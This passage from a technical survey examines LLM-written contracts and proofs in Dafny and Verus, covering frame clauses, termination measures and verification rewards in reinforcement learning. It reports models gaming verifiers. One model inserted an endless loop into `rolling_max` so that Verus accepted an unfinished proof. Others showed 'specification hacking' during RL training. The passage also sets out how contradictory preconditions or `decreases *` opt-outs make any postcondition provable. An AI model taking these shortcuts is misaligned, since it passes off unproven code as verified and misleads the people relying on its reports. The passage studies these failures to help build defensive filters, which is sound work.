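This clause forbids overlap between the buffer and the output location. A postcondition that specified the sum in terms of the buffer's original contents would also have exposed the problem, because its proof would fail for overlapping pointers. None of the three checks tests directly for a missing separation clause, so the counts of error-free frames don't show how often models omit one.

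Dafny has the same problem in a milder form. A Dafny array parameter cannot start in the middle of another array, but two parameters can refer to the same array:

```dafny
method AddFirstTwo(buf: array<int>, out: array<int>, k: int)
  requires buf.Length >= 2 && 0 <= k < out.Length
  modifies out
{
  out[k] := buf[0];
  out[k] := out[k] + buf[1];
}
```

If `buf` holds [3, 5], the call `AddFirstTwo(buf, buf, 1)` stores 6 instead of 8. The method writes only to `out`, so Dafny accepts it. If the contract also includes `ensures out[k] == old(buf[0] + buf[1])`, Dafny rejects the body until the contract requires `buf != out`. In Verus, the natural translation takes a shared reference to the buffer and a mutable reference to the output, and the Rust compiler rejects calls where they overlap.

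### Frame errors among rejected contracts

Other studies examine contracts that the verifier rejected. They show whether frames are hard for models, but a rejected contract does not give anyone false confidence.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, built the DafnyComp benchmark from 300 verified Dafny programs, each of which chains two to five functions so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. They removed every `requires`, `ensures`, `reads`, `modifies` and `decreases` clause from the function and method headers and asked 13 models to restore them. On average, Dafny accepted 3.7% of the results, compared with at least 58% on two earlier benchmarks of single functions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7% of the problems within eight attempts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

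Xu and colleagues put 39.2% of the failures in a category they call "specification fragility", which covers small omissions, conditions that are slightly too strong or too weak, and inconsistent `reads` and `modifies` clauses. In a typical case, one function's postcondition is too weak to establish the next function's precondition, and the proofs later in the chain also fail. Because the category mixes frame errors with several other kinds, the 39.2% figure is not a frame error rate.

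Frames may not have mattered much in these programs, because Xu and colleagues built them from LeetCode functions with a single input and a single output, and functions that pass on a returned value often don't need to modify existing data. The scoring could also miss the more dangerous errors. A restored contract counts as correct if Dafny accepts the program, so a frame that is too wide passes as long as the callers still verify.

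*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 630 C programs with ACSL contracts. Faulty loop invariants were the most common error. Errors were also concentrated in preconditions, postconditions and `loop assigns` clauses, and models omitted clauses more often than they added unnecessary ones. A `loop assigns` clause lists what a loop may change. For example, if an inner loop fills an array, the outer loop's clause must include the array and both loop counters.

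These counts are approximate because they come from comparing text. The researchers matched each clause in a failed output with similar clauses in the reference contract. They counted unmatched reference clauses as missing and unmatched model clauses as extra, so a correct clause worded differently from the reference could produce two errors. The counts also exclude every contract that passed the verifier.

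A study of VeriFast, a verifier based on separation logic, found more problems with memory. In this logic, a precondition describes the pieces of memory that a function owns. The function may access only those, so the precondition also limits what it can change, much as a frame clause does. Any two pieces listed side by side must not overlap, so a precondition that included both the buffer and the output of `parse_value` would rule out the overlapping call.

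In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three models to complete the specifications of 303 C functions, each presented in three ways. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. The researchers then repaired 354 of the failures by hand and recorded 1,652 errors while doing so. In 858 of these errors (51.9%), the proof lacked a description of some piece of memory that VeriFast needed at that point.

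Most of these errors concern proof steps. For instance, a VeriFast proof may have to unfold the predicate that describes a whole list before it can read a field of one node, and the models often left out such commands. Fan and colleagues classed only 102 of the 1,652 errors as logically wrong or insufficient specifications. The 51.9% figure therefore shows that models struggle to account for memory in this kind of proof, but it is a poor measure of how often they choose the wrong frame.

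In the same study, models that received only an English description of a function's behaviour wrote 909 contracts, of which 114 were weaker than intended. When the models received a formal contract to work from, two of 909 were too weak with the basic version and none with a more detailed one. These counts include contracts that VeriFast rejected as well as those it accepted. Some of the 114 may have failed to protect memory, but the study's categories do not separate that fault from other missing guarantees. English descriptions can also be read in more than one way, and the two people who classified each contract often disagreed at first.

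### Comparing final heap states in Dafny

An evaluation that checks only return values will miss many frame errors. For example, `SetFirst` should change only an array's first element and returns nothing, so a checker has to compare the array's contents after the call to judge the contract.

Silva and colleagues do this in DafnyCert. Their definition of a method's output includes the final state of everything in its `modifies` frame, so a contract counts as strong only if it determines that state as well as the return value. In simplified form, their check for `SetFirst` looks like this:

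```dafny
method CheckSetFirst(a1: array<int>, a2: array<int>)
  requires a1 != a2 && a1.Length > 0
  requires a1[..] == a2[..]
  modifies a1, a2
  ensures a1[..] == a2[..]
{
  SetFirst(a1);
  SetFirst(a2);
}
```

The two arrays start with equal contents but occupy separate memory, so the first call cannot affect the second. Suppose both hold [5, 3, 7]. If the contract guarantees only that the first element will be 9, one call could produce [9, 3, 7] and the other [9, 0, 0]. Dafny cannot prove that the arrays are equal at the end, so the contract gets no certificate of strength. If the contract also guarantees that the other elements stay unchanged, both calls must produce [9, 3, 7]. The proof can then succeed, although Silva and colleagues note that methods that modify the heap may need extra proof steps.

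An earlier checker left out some of these comparisons. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) checks a contract by creating an arbitrary output, assuming that it satisfies the contract, and having Dafny try to prove that it equals the output of a real call. If a method should return the larger of `a` and `b`, but its postcondition requires only a result of at least `a`, the proof fails because many other values satisfy that postcondition.

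According to Silva and colleagues, this checker omits the comparison for an array that a method both modifies and returns. It also ignores changes to the fields of the object the method is called on. It would not compare the limit in the faulty `Deposit` method, which adds money to an account but resets its limit. The checker could therefore rate a contract as strong even if it does not constrain such data.

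The checker can also fail a strong contract. One benchmark method with such a contract returns a new array containing the squares of the input's elements. The checker creates an arbitrary array with the right squares and then calls the method. Dafny cannot prove that the arbitrary array existed before the call, so the method's frame does not guarantee that its contents stay unchanged. After the call, Dafny can no longer prove that the array holds the squares, and the comparison fails. DafnyCert avoids this by making two real calls.

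The omitted comparisons did no visible harm on these benchmarks. DafnyCert certified as strong all 453 contracts that the older checker had proved strong. This supports the older checker's proofs, but it may only mean that the benchmarks contain few methods for which the omissions matter.

When Silva and colleagues cannot prove that a contract is strong, they look for a second method body that meets the contract but behaves differently. To find one, they added several automatic code changes, including one that sets the first or last element of a collection to a default value. Applied to a correct `SetFirst`, this change could turn the result [9, 3, 7] into [9, 3, 0], which the weaker contract still allows. Their final run omitted it because, in a trial on 491 methods, a smaller set of 12 changes exposed every weak contract that the full set did.

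DafnyCert could provide part of the missing measurement for Dafny, but its totals combine contracts that underspecify a return value with contracts that underspecify heap data. The dataset also excludes classes whose objects refer to other objects of the same class, such as linked-list nodes. AutoFraming's benchmark has a similar gap, so both studies provide the least evidence about the data structures whose frames are hardest to write. Silva and colleagues expect industrial Dafny programs to use more heap data than their benchmark methods do.

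### Why Verus results rarely mention frames

Verus has no frame clause for ordinary functions, so it has no specific error message for a missing guarantee about unchanged data. The omission appears as a failed postcondition, loop invariant or assertion, often in the caller. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors from two Verus repair systems into 35 types, none of them specific to frames. Such error counts cannot measure how often a model omitted a statement of what stays the same behind a mutable reference.

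Operating system code would be a good place to look for frame errors. A function that updates one entry in a page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory, should normally leave the other entries alone, and its contract has to guarantee this. *KVerus* (2026) uses the verified memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust, to illustrate the difficulty of generating proofs in a large project, where a single proof may depend on definitions and lemmas from several files. But *KVerus* is about generating proofs, not about whether a model would choose the right guarantees for such a function.

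Wang and colleagues compare generated Verus contracts with reference contracts, which could expose a missing frame guarantee. If the reference requires a deposit to leave the account's limit unchanged and the generated contract does not, the generated postcondition cannot imply the reference postcondition. Other missing guarantees cause the same failure, so somebody would have to sort the failures by cause to count the frame errors. If the reference also omits the limit, the two contracts can be provably equivalent and still allow a deposit to reset it.

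## Proofs that hold only if the program stops

A verifier can accept code that never returns, even when the contract admits every valid input, describes the result exactly and protects all other data. The obligation P(s) ∧ C(s, s′) ⇒ Q(s, s′) covers only runs that reach a final state, so proving it establishes partial correctness, which means that the postcondition holds if the program stops. Total correctness also requires the program to stop.

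Kansas State University's *Termination*, a chapter of a course text, illustrates the difference with a method that multiplies two integers by repeated addition. In Dafny's notation, its loop would look like this:

```dafny
sum, count := 0, 0;
while count != n
  invariant sum == m * count
{
  sum := sum + m;
  count := count + 1;
}
```

If m is 4 and n is 3, `sum` takes the values 4, 8 and 12, and the loop exits with the right answer. If n is −1, `count` increases from 0 and never reaches −1, so the loop never ends. The method has no precondition, so its contract covers negative numbers too, and Logika, the course's verifier, accepts the method.

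### The rule for loops

Let I be a loop's invariant and B its guard, the condition for another iteration. The partial-correctness rule is:

If {I ∧ B} body {I} holds, then {I} while B { body } {I ∧ ¬B} holds.

If one pass through the loop body preserves the invariant I, any number of passes will too, and the loop exits only when the guard B is false. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists the resulting checks in Dafny. The invariant must hold at the start, each iteration must preserve it, and the invariant and the negated guard together must imply the postcondition.

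For the multiplication loop, I is `sum == m * count` and the negated guard is `count == n`, so `sum` equals `m * n` on exit. This derivation doesn't require n to be 0 or more. The guard `count < n` would have exposed the problem. Unlike `count != n`, it also lets the loop exit when `count` is greater than n, so the proof would need the extra invariant `count <= n`, which is false at the start if n is −1.

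A guard that is always true permits none:

1. With B = true, the exit condition I ∧ ¬B becomes I ∧ false, which is false.
2. The verifier may therefore assume `false` on the line after the loop.
3. From `false` it can prove any postcondition.

Here is a method whose contract describes the integer square root, with a body that computes nothing:

```dafny
method SquareRoot(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
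  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
  r := 0;
}
```

For n = 9, the postcondition requires r to be 3, but the last line sets it to 0. Dafny accepts the method because execution never reaches that line. The two `decreases *` clauses turn off the termination check, which would otherwise reject the loop.

The logic resembles that of a contradictory precondition, but verifying callers does not expose this mistake. Every natural number satisfies the precondition of `SquareRoot`, so a test that looks for admissible inputs passes. The call `SquareRoot(9)` also verifies, and the caller may assume that the result is 3. The caller's proof still establishes partial correctness, because the program never reaches the code after the call.

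### A method that borrows its own postcondition

Recursion produces the same effect without a loop:

```dafny
method SquareRoot(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
  decreases *
{
  r := SquareRoot(n);
}
```

The verifier treats the inner call like any other call and assumes its postcondition. It has to prove the same postcondition for the outer call, so the proof succeeds immediately.

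The partial-correctness rule for recursion permits this apparently circular reasoning. To prove {P} f {Q}, a verifier checks the body of f while assuming {P} f {Q} for the recursive calls inside it. In any run that stops, some innermost call makes no further recursive calls, so its result is correct without the assumption. The call that made it can rely on that result, and so on up to the first call. A run of this `SquareRoot` has no innermost call, so it never stops and the rule guarantees nothing about its result.

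The recursive version is also harder to detect. Smoke testing catches the `while true` version because the verifier can prove an `assert false` added after the loop. After the recursive call, the verifier can assume only that `r` is the square root of `n`. That fact is consistent, so `assert false` fails to verify, as it would in sound code, even though no run reaches it.

### The rule with a termination measure

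Total correctness needs a measure V, an integer computed from the program's state. The rule for loops becomes:

Let I be a loop's invariant, B its guard and V an integer expression. Suppose that I ∧ B ⇒ V ≥ 0, and that {I ∧ B ∧ V = v} body {I ∧ V < v} holds for every integer v. Then a loop that starts in a state satisfying I stops in a state satisfying I ∧ ¬B.

The rule also requires each run of the body to stop. Since V falls by at least 1 per iteration and cannot be negative when an iteration begins, a loop that starts with V = 10 runs at most 11 times. For recursion, the measure at each inner call must be smaller than it was when the outer call began. Diffblue's CBMC documentation credits the technique to Robert Floyd.

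In the multiplication loop, the natural measure is `n - count`. If `n` is −1, the measure is negative when the first iteration begins, so the proof fails and the programmer has to add `requires n >= 0` or handle negative numbers separately. The empty `while true` loop has no valid measure because its body changes nothing, so V never decreases. The recursive `SquareRoot` calls itself with the same `n`, so no measure of `n` decreases either.

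A termination measure does not guarantee that code finishes quickly. A loop that counts down from 2⁶⁴ satisfies the rule, although it would run for about 585 years at a billion iterations per second. But because the loop eventually exits, it does not let anyone avoid a proof, and the verifier has to establish the postcondition from a state that the program can reach.

### A binary search that stops shrinking

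The endless loops so far look deliberate. An ordinary slip can have the same effect, as in this binary search with the correct precondition for a sorted array:

```dafny
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < a.Length ==> a[p] <= a[q]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != key
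{
  var lo := 0;         // first position still to search
  var hi := a.Length;  // one past the last such position
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < lo ==> a[k] != key
    invariant forall k :: hi <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != key
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid; }  // should be mid + 1
    else if key < a[mid] { hi := mid; }
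    else { return mid; }
  }
  r := -1;
}
```

The key can only be at a position from `lo` up to, but not including, `hi`. When `a[mid]` is too small, the search should continue from `mid + 1`, but this version keeps `mid` in the range. Take the array [5] and the key 7:

1. At the start, `lo` is 0 and `hi` is 1. The first invariant becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 1, and the other two have no positions to check.
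2. The value of `mid` is (0 + 1) / 2, which rounds down to 0.
3. Since `a[0]` is 5 and 5 < 7, the method sets `lo` to 0, which it already was.
4. The next iteration starts in the same state, so the invariant holds forever and the loop never exits.

The invariant also holds for every other array. If `a[mid] < key` and the array is sorted, no position before `mid` can hold the key, so setting `lo` to `mid` is safe, though it may not shrink the search range. On exit, `lo` equals `hi`, so the invariants together exclude every position and −1 is the right answer. All the obligations for partial correctness therefore hold.

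No measure can prove that the loop terminates. A measure depends only on the state, and step 4 returns to the same state, so the measure's value cannot have fallen. Dafny would try `hi - lo`, which is 1 both before and after the iteration. With `lo := mid + 1`, `hi - lo` falls from 1 to 0 and the proof succeeds.

The faulty method always finds a key that is present. It also correctly returns −1 if the key is smaller than every element or the array is empty. It hangs when the key is absent and larger than the first element. A test suite that searches only for keys in the array would pass.

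### How Dafny proves termination

By default, Dafny tries to prove that every loop and every recursive function or method terminates. It guesses a termination measure, so programmers often don't write one. According to Dafny's *Termination* guide, for a loop guard of the form `A < B`, Dafny guesses `B - A`. For a recursive function, the default measure is its parameters. If a `decreases` clause lists several values, Dafny compares them lexicographically, so the first value that changes must decrease, and later ones may change in any way.

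The guide also has a loop that starts at `i = 0`, adds 5 to `i` on each iteration and continues while `i < 11`. The measure `11 - i` takes the values 11, 6, 1 and −4. Dafny accepts the negative value because the guard is false by then, which is why the rule above requires V ≥ 0 only when B is true.

Dafny's guess about what decreases can fail even when the code does stop. *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* shows a 2017 example in which Dafny guesses that the distance between `i` and `n/2` decreases with each iteration. The distance never grows, but some iterations leave it unchanged, so Dafny reports that it cannot prove termination and suggests a `decreases` clause.

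Sometimes a useful measure is not visible in the code. The Dafny reference manual has a method that walks along a linked list until it finds a zero. Its guard tests only whether the current node exists and holds a nonzero number, so each node has a ghost field with the sequence of elements from that node to the end. The measure is the length of the first node's sequence minus the number of nodes passed. For the list [5, 8], the values are 2, 1 and 0. A node that pointed to itself would break this proof and make the walk endless. The method's precondition rules this out by requiring each node's sequence to be one element longer than the next node's.

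Models also have to supply termination measures. Zeng and colleagues show a rejected program that explores land cells in a grid and uses the total number of cells minus the number of visited land cells as its measure. The measure is reasonable, but Dafny could not prove that it decreases or that it stays at or above 0. They attribute the failure to missing intermediate proof steps. The right repair is to supply those steps, but writing `decreases *` is much shorter and also removes both errors.

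### What `decreases *` tells a reviewer

The clause `decreases *` tells Dafny to skip the termination proof. Dafny's *Specifications*, a chapter of the reference manual, allows it on loops and compiled methods. A method that contains such a loop, or calls a method marked this way, must carry the same clause:

```dafny
method Caller()
  decreases *  // required, because SquareRoot has it
{
  var r := SquareRoot(9);
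  assert r == 3;
}
```

Every direct or indirect caller therefore needs `decreases *` too. If a program's `Main` method verifies without it, Dafny has checked termination for everything that `Main` can reach, apart from trusted code. If a trusted method lacks `decreases *`, Dafny also assumes, without checking, that the method terminates.

Dafny does not allow `decreases *` on functions, lemmas or other ghost methods, because a proof could then rely on a nonterminating call that the compiler removes. If a compiled method never terminates, the program never reaches the code whose proof relied on it. Lemma calls are removed during compilation, so if a nonterminating lemma could ensure `false`, the program would run the code after the call even though that code's proof was invalid.

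A reviewer who sees `decreases *` can infer that Dafny has not proved that the method terminates, and should read its postcondition as holding only if the method returns. The clause does not show that the method ever hangs. The guide's example halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, repeating until it reaches 1. Whether this always stops is the Collatz conjecture, which the guide describes as an open problem. The clause also doesn't show which loop or call made it necessary, or whether the programmer intended the method to run forever or gave up on finding a termination measure. A comment can explain that, and a reviewer can try deleting the clause to see which termination error Dafny reports.

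The absence of `decreases *` is strong evidence of termination, but not proof. *Proving False in Object-Oriented Verification Programs by Exploiting Non-Termination* (2022) describes a way around Dafny's termination check. Dafny looks for recursion by analysing which functions and methods call each other. The example hid the recursion in an object's field, which held a function that called the same field again with the same object. Dafny assumed that this call produced a value, although the value's type had a function with the postcondition `false`. A method with no `decreases *` could then ensure `false`. The non-terminating call was in ghost code, which the compiler removes, so the compiled method would return normally. The example uses syntax from before Dafny 4. It took deliberate effort to build, and a model is much more likely to use `decreases *`.

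### How Verus came to require a measure

Verus originally checked termination only in specifications and proofs. A table of function modes that Lattuada and colleagues published in March 2023 lists those two modes as "must terminate" and executable code as "nontermination ok". Their first example, a Fibonacci function, has a loop with an invariant but no termination measure.

An older version of the Verus guide explains why specifications needed the stricter rule. A specification function defined by `bogus(i) = bogus(i) + 1` would imply that 0 equals 1, and a proof function that only calls itself could ensure `false`. Verus rejects both. But the same version includes executable loops and a recursive executable function without `decreases` clauses, which Verus accepted. A recursive square root like the one above would presumably have verified with no special clause to warn a reader.

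Early work on model-written proofs followed this convention. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) opens with a function that counts the digits in a string. The recursive specification function has the clause `decreases seq.len()`, but the executable loop has only invariants and no `decreases` clause. The system proved 137 of 150 tasks. For code with loops, such a proof established only partial correctness. However, the tasks supplied the code, and most of it was probably ordinary code that stops.

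*Lightweight termination checking*, a chapter of the Verus guide, gives the current rule. It still states that "nontermination is allowed for exec functions", where "exec" means executable. But by default, Verus now requires that "recursive exec functions and loops in exec mode have a decreases clause". Functions that call each other in a cycle also count as recursive.

The chapter does not give a date for the change. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, a February 2026 paper about generating training data, describes a Verus release in fall 2025 that broke older programs. The paper lists mandatory `decreases` clauses among the changes its dataset had to accommodate, so the rule was in force by late 2025. A Verus result from before then may not include a termination check, even if the current version would require one.

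The check is weaker than Dafny's. Verus proves that a function stops on the assumption that every function it calls stops, and the chapter says the check "should be treated as a lint, not a complete guarantee of termination". A lint is an automatic warning about suspicious code. Programmers can disable this one for a function, a module or a whole crate (Rust's unit of compilation) with the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`, and callers do not have to repeat it:

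```rust
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn wait_forever()
    ensures
        false,
{
    loop { }
}

fn square_root(n: u32) -> (r: u32)
    ensures
        r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1),
{
    wait_forever();
    0
}
```

`square_root` contains no loop or recursion, so it needs no termination measure. After the call, Verus assumes `false` and can prove that 0 is the square root of every number. The contract of `square_root` contains no warning for callers. In Dafny, both methods would need `decreases *`.

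| | Verus originally | Verus now | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and lemmas | must stop | must stop | must stop |
| Loops and recursion in executable code | no measure needed | written measure required by default | measure required by default, often guessed |
| How to opt out | not needed | attribute on a function, module or crate | `decreases *` on the loop or method |
| What callers must declare | nothing | nothing | `decreases *` |

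A second attribute, `assume_termination`, tells Verus to assume that a function stops. The Verus reference page *Attributes* says it is currently unneeded because the termination check does not examine callees. If Verus adds a stricter check, this attribute would become another assumption for reviewers to find.

*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) describes written guidance for models that verify linked lists in Verus. The guidance requires invariants and a `decreases` clause for every loop or recursion. The clause helps only if its proof is genuine, and an `assume` inside a loop can support a false termination proof just as it can support a false postcondition. One of the paper's runs, with Codex 5.2, left 46 `assume` statements, while two runs with Claude 4.8 left none.

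### The endless loop in `rolling_max`

Under the old rule, at least one model used an endless loop to get an unfinished proof past Verus. The evidence is in an appendix to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. The paper presents VeruSyn, a system in which models generate Rust programs with contracts and proofs, and the programs that Verus accepts become training data for the next model.

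The function `rolling_max` takes a list of numbers and should return, for each position, the largest number so far. For [1, 3, 2], the result is [1, 3, 3]. Here is the model's version, with the body of the first loop abbreviated:

```rust
fn rolling_max(numbers: Vec<i32>) -> (result: Vec<i32>)
    ensures
        result.len() == numbers.len(),
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < numbers.len()
            ==> result[i] == seq_max(numbers@.take(i + 1)),
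{
    let mut max_so_far = i32::MIN;
    let mut result = Vec::with_capacity(numbers.len());
    for pos in 0..numbers.len() {
        // update max_so_far and append it to result
    }
    loop {
        assert(true);
    }
    result
}
```

The contract and the calculation are correct, but the proof is missing. The `for` loop has no invariants, so Verus would have almost no facts about `result` after it. A valid proof would add invariants stating that `result` has one element for each number processed, that each element is correct, and that `max_so_far` is the largest number seen. The model instead put an endless loop before the return, which let Verus assume `false` at the last line and accept the function.

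Verus removes `assert(true)` before compilation because it is part of the proof, which leaves an empty endless loop. Given [1, 3, 2], the compiled function would build the correct list [1, 3, 3] but never return it.

VeruSyn applied three policies against such shortcuts. The first uses a program to compare the contract before and after the model's edits, which catches changes to the specification, which the paper calls the most common form of cheating. The second filters for added assumptions, such as `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`. Neither policy catches `rolling_max`, because its contract is unchanged and it contains no added assumptions. The third policy, against endless loops, relies on newer versions of Verus, which reject a loop without a valid measure.

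Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct updated the existing data by adding termination measures to the programs that the new Verus rejected and renaming some library modules. Verus was then run again, the other filters were applied, and the programs that still failed were discarded. The dataset shrank from 7.7 million accepted programs to 6.9 million.

The paper does not count endless loops separately, and the 0.8 million discarded programs are not a substitute for that count. Some of them may have stopped but been discarded because the model could not find a measure or failed to update the library names. The update could also have removed an endless loop from a program that was then kept. `rolling_max` therefore shows that a model found the shortcut and Verus accepted it, but not how often this happened.

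The assumption markers that the paper names do not include the opt-out attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`, so a model could still use it to avoid proving termination. A filter for current Verus code should reject the attribute unless the task calls for it, and should check for it on modules and crates as well as on individual functions.

When the task supplies the code and the model writes only the proof, a simpler filter is to check whether the code has changed. Yang and colleagues treat any change to the Rust code as cheating and use a tool that compares programs by their syntax. Such a comparison would have rejected `rolling_max` even under the old Verus rule, because of the inserted loop. It doesn't help when the model also writes the code, because there is no original to compare with.

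### Why comparing contracts misses the problem

A comparison between a generated contract and a reference contract covers only their preconditions and postconditions, not the code. If somebody deletes the endless loop from `rolling_max` and completes the proof, the precondition and postcondition don't change, so any such comparison must produce the same result for both versions. The equivalence proofs of Wang and colleagues and the strength certificates of Silva and colleagues would therefore both fail to detect nontermination if the verifier's termination check were off.

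Tests that check a contract against known inputs and outputs also miss this fault. The contract of `rolling_max` is good, so it would pass every such test. It allows [1, 3, 2] as an input, and for that input it accepts [1, 3, 3] as the output and rejects [1, 3, 2]. The function is at fault because it never returns the output the contract describes.

Running the compiled function with a time limit exposes the nontermination. `rolling_max` hangs on every input, including the empty list, so a single test is enough. The binary search needs a better-chosen input, such as the array `[5]` with the key `7`. For the multiplication loop, the test must include a negative `n`.

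A timeout suggests that a run is endless but doesn't prove it, because the code may just be slow. For small functions with small inputs, a timeout after a few seconds is strong evidence. A tool can sometimes prove that a run is endless by recording the program's state. If a deterministic program with no outside input returns to exactly the same state, it will repeat the same steps forever. This works for the binary search after one iteration, but it would not work for the multiplication loop with n = −1, because `count` is different on every iteration.

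Other tools try to prove that a program can run forever. Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024), in *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, ran such a tool on large codebases and libraries, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the XML parser libxml2. It found several previously unreported non-termination bugs. Endless loops are therefore an ordinary bug in mature, human-written code, and a partial-correctness proof would not have ruled them out.

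### Programs that are meant to keep running

Web servers, operating systems and event loops are not supposed to stop, so a termination proof for them would reveal a bug. The Dafny guide gives a stream processor as a legitimate use of `decreases *`. This is a good reason to have an opt-out, but it applies to the outermost loop and rarely to the work done inside it. In simplified form:

```dafny
method Serve(s: Server)
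  requires s.Valid()
  modifies s
  decreases *
{
  while true
    invariant s.Valid()
    decreases *
  {
    var request := Receive();        // may wait forever
    var reply := s.Handle(request);  // must stop
    Send(request, reply);            // requires a correct reply
  }
}
```

A postcondition on `Serve` would be useless, because Dafny would accept any postcondition. The accurate one is `ensures false`, which tells callers that the method never returns. The useful guarantees belong in the invariant, which states that the server's data stays valid from one request to the next, in the postcondition of `Handle`, which describes a correct reply, and in the precondition of `Send`, which requires one. Dafny has to prove these facts for every iteration, even though the loop never ends, because each iteration reaches the points where they must hold.

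`Handle` should not have `decreases *`, so that Dafny must prove that the work on each request stops. If `Handle` could loop forever, its postcondition might hold vacuously, and the proof that `Send` receives a correct reply might be vacuous too. `Receive` should have `decreases *` because it waits for outside input that may never come. In Verus, the programmer should put the opt-out attribute only on the serving function, because applying it to the whole crate would also turn off the termination check for `Handle`.

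Even this contract does not guarantee that every request eventually gets a reply, because the server might receive requests in an order that leaves one waiting forever. A guarantee that something will eventually happen is a liveness property, and it concerns a whole infinite run rather than one starting state and one final state. Temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", can express such properties. Anvil, one of the Verus projects that supplied test problems for *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, includes a temporal-logic library and a verified controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Anvil's developers proved liveness for such controllers.

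Some code should stop under certain conditions and may run forever otherwise. ACSL can express this with the clause `terminates p`, which, as a message on the Frama-C mailing list explains, requires a function to stop whenever p is true at the start and the precondition holds. For the multiplication method, the clause would be `terminates n >= 0`. The clause `terminates false` requires only partial correctness. AdaCore's *SPARK 24 Release Notes* describe a similar change in SPARK, a version of the Ada language built for verification. Its verifier previously supported mainly programs that always return normally, and SPARK 24 made termination an explicit part of the contract that can depend on a condition. Dafny's `decreases *` cannot depend on a condition, so a programmer who knows when a method stops has to put that condition in the precondition or split the method in two.

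## What happens when passing the verifier is the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A verifier is a convenient scorer because it needs no human judge. But if the model also writes the contract, and every accepted program scores 1, the model can raise its score by making the contract easier to prove.

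The easiest way to pass the verifier is to write a contradictory precondition. One extra `requires` clause makes every postcondition provable, and neither Dafny nor Verus reports an error by default. An endless loop is nearly as easy to write, but both tools reject it unless the model also adds an opt-out, which is `decreases *` in Dafny and the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` in current Verus. The default therefore catches accidental endless loops, but doesn't stop a model that has learned to add the opt-out.

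Dafny and Verus both accept a contract with a gap in its frame, but the gap gains the model less, since the body still has to meet its postcondition. The model only avoids proving that other data stays the same. In Dafny, it would write a broad clause such as `modifies this` and leave out postconditions such as `limit == old(limit)`. Omitting `modifies` would not help, because the default frame is empty. In Verus, a `&mut` parameter already permits the change, so the model only has to leave out the postcondition.

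### How training amplifies a rare shortcut

The four training experiments below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and an attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts are honest but fail, with reward 0, and the eighth passes with a contradictory precondition, with reward 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the shortcut gets an advantage of 2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. If all eight attempts later use the shortcut, every advantage is 0 and the reward no longer contributes to the update.

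With 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each, the model makes 128 attempts per step. About one in a thousand of Wang and colleagues' accepted files had a false precondition, and a shortcut that rare would appear about once every eight steps.

### Weak contracts in a Dafny training run

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis from May 2026, reports a reinforcement learning run of about 500 steps. The tasks were programming exercises translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt gave an English description, a contract and an empty method body, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to write the body.

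An attempt earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause, or if it contained `assume false` or the annotation `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. Programs that only compile earn 0.1, so between 53% and 58% of the validation programs verified at that step. By the end of the run, the validation reward had fallen to 0.539 while the training reward had reached 0.752, a sign of overfitting.

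To find where the gains came from, the thesis examined five validation prompts logged at each checkpoint. The model's additions to the prompts quickly became short, and its outputs barely changed between checkpoints. The thesis interprets this collapse as "specification hacking" and names three patterns.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, which the thesis calls a trivial specification. The model's method body was just `result := 0;`. In another task, the contract leaked the answer through a helper function that computes a farm's remaining area from its two sides as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The postcondition required the result to equal that function's value, and the model's body only called the function.

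The third pattern was a drift towards programs that compile but do not verify, which the 0.1 credit encouraged.

The Cowbell Packing program is the most worrying of these because it is wrong yet has a valid proof. The farm program is correct, returning 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 for a 3 by 4 farm as its contract requires, but the model has learned nothing about deriving the formula. Programs that compile but fail verification can't mislead anyone who checks the verifier's result.

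None of the three patterns involves a contradictory precondition, a frame clause or nontermination. The absence of contradictory preconditions is unsurprising, since an attempt that added one would have scored 0. But the check compared only `requires` and `ensures` clauses, so the model could have added `decreases *` and an endless loop and still earned the full reward. It may have had little reason to do so when `result := 0` could satisfy the contract. Five prompts are too few to rule out a rare behaviour.

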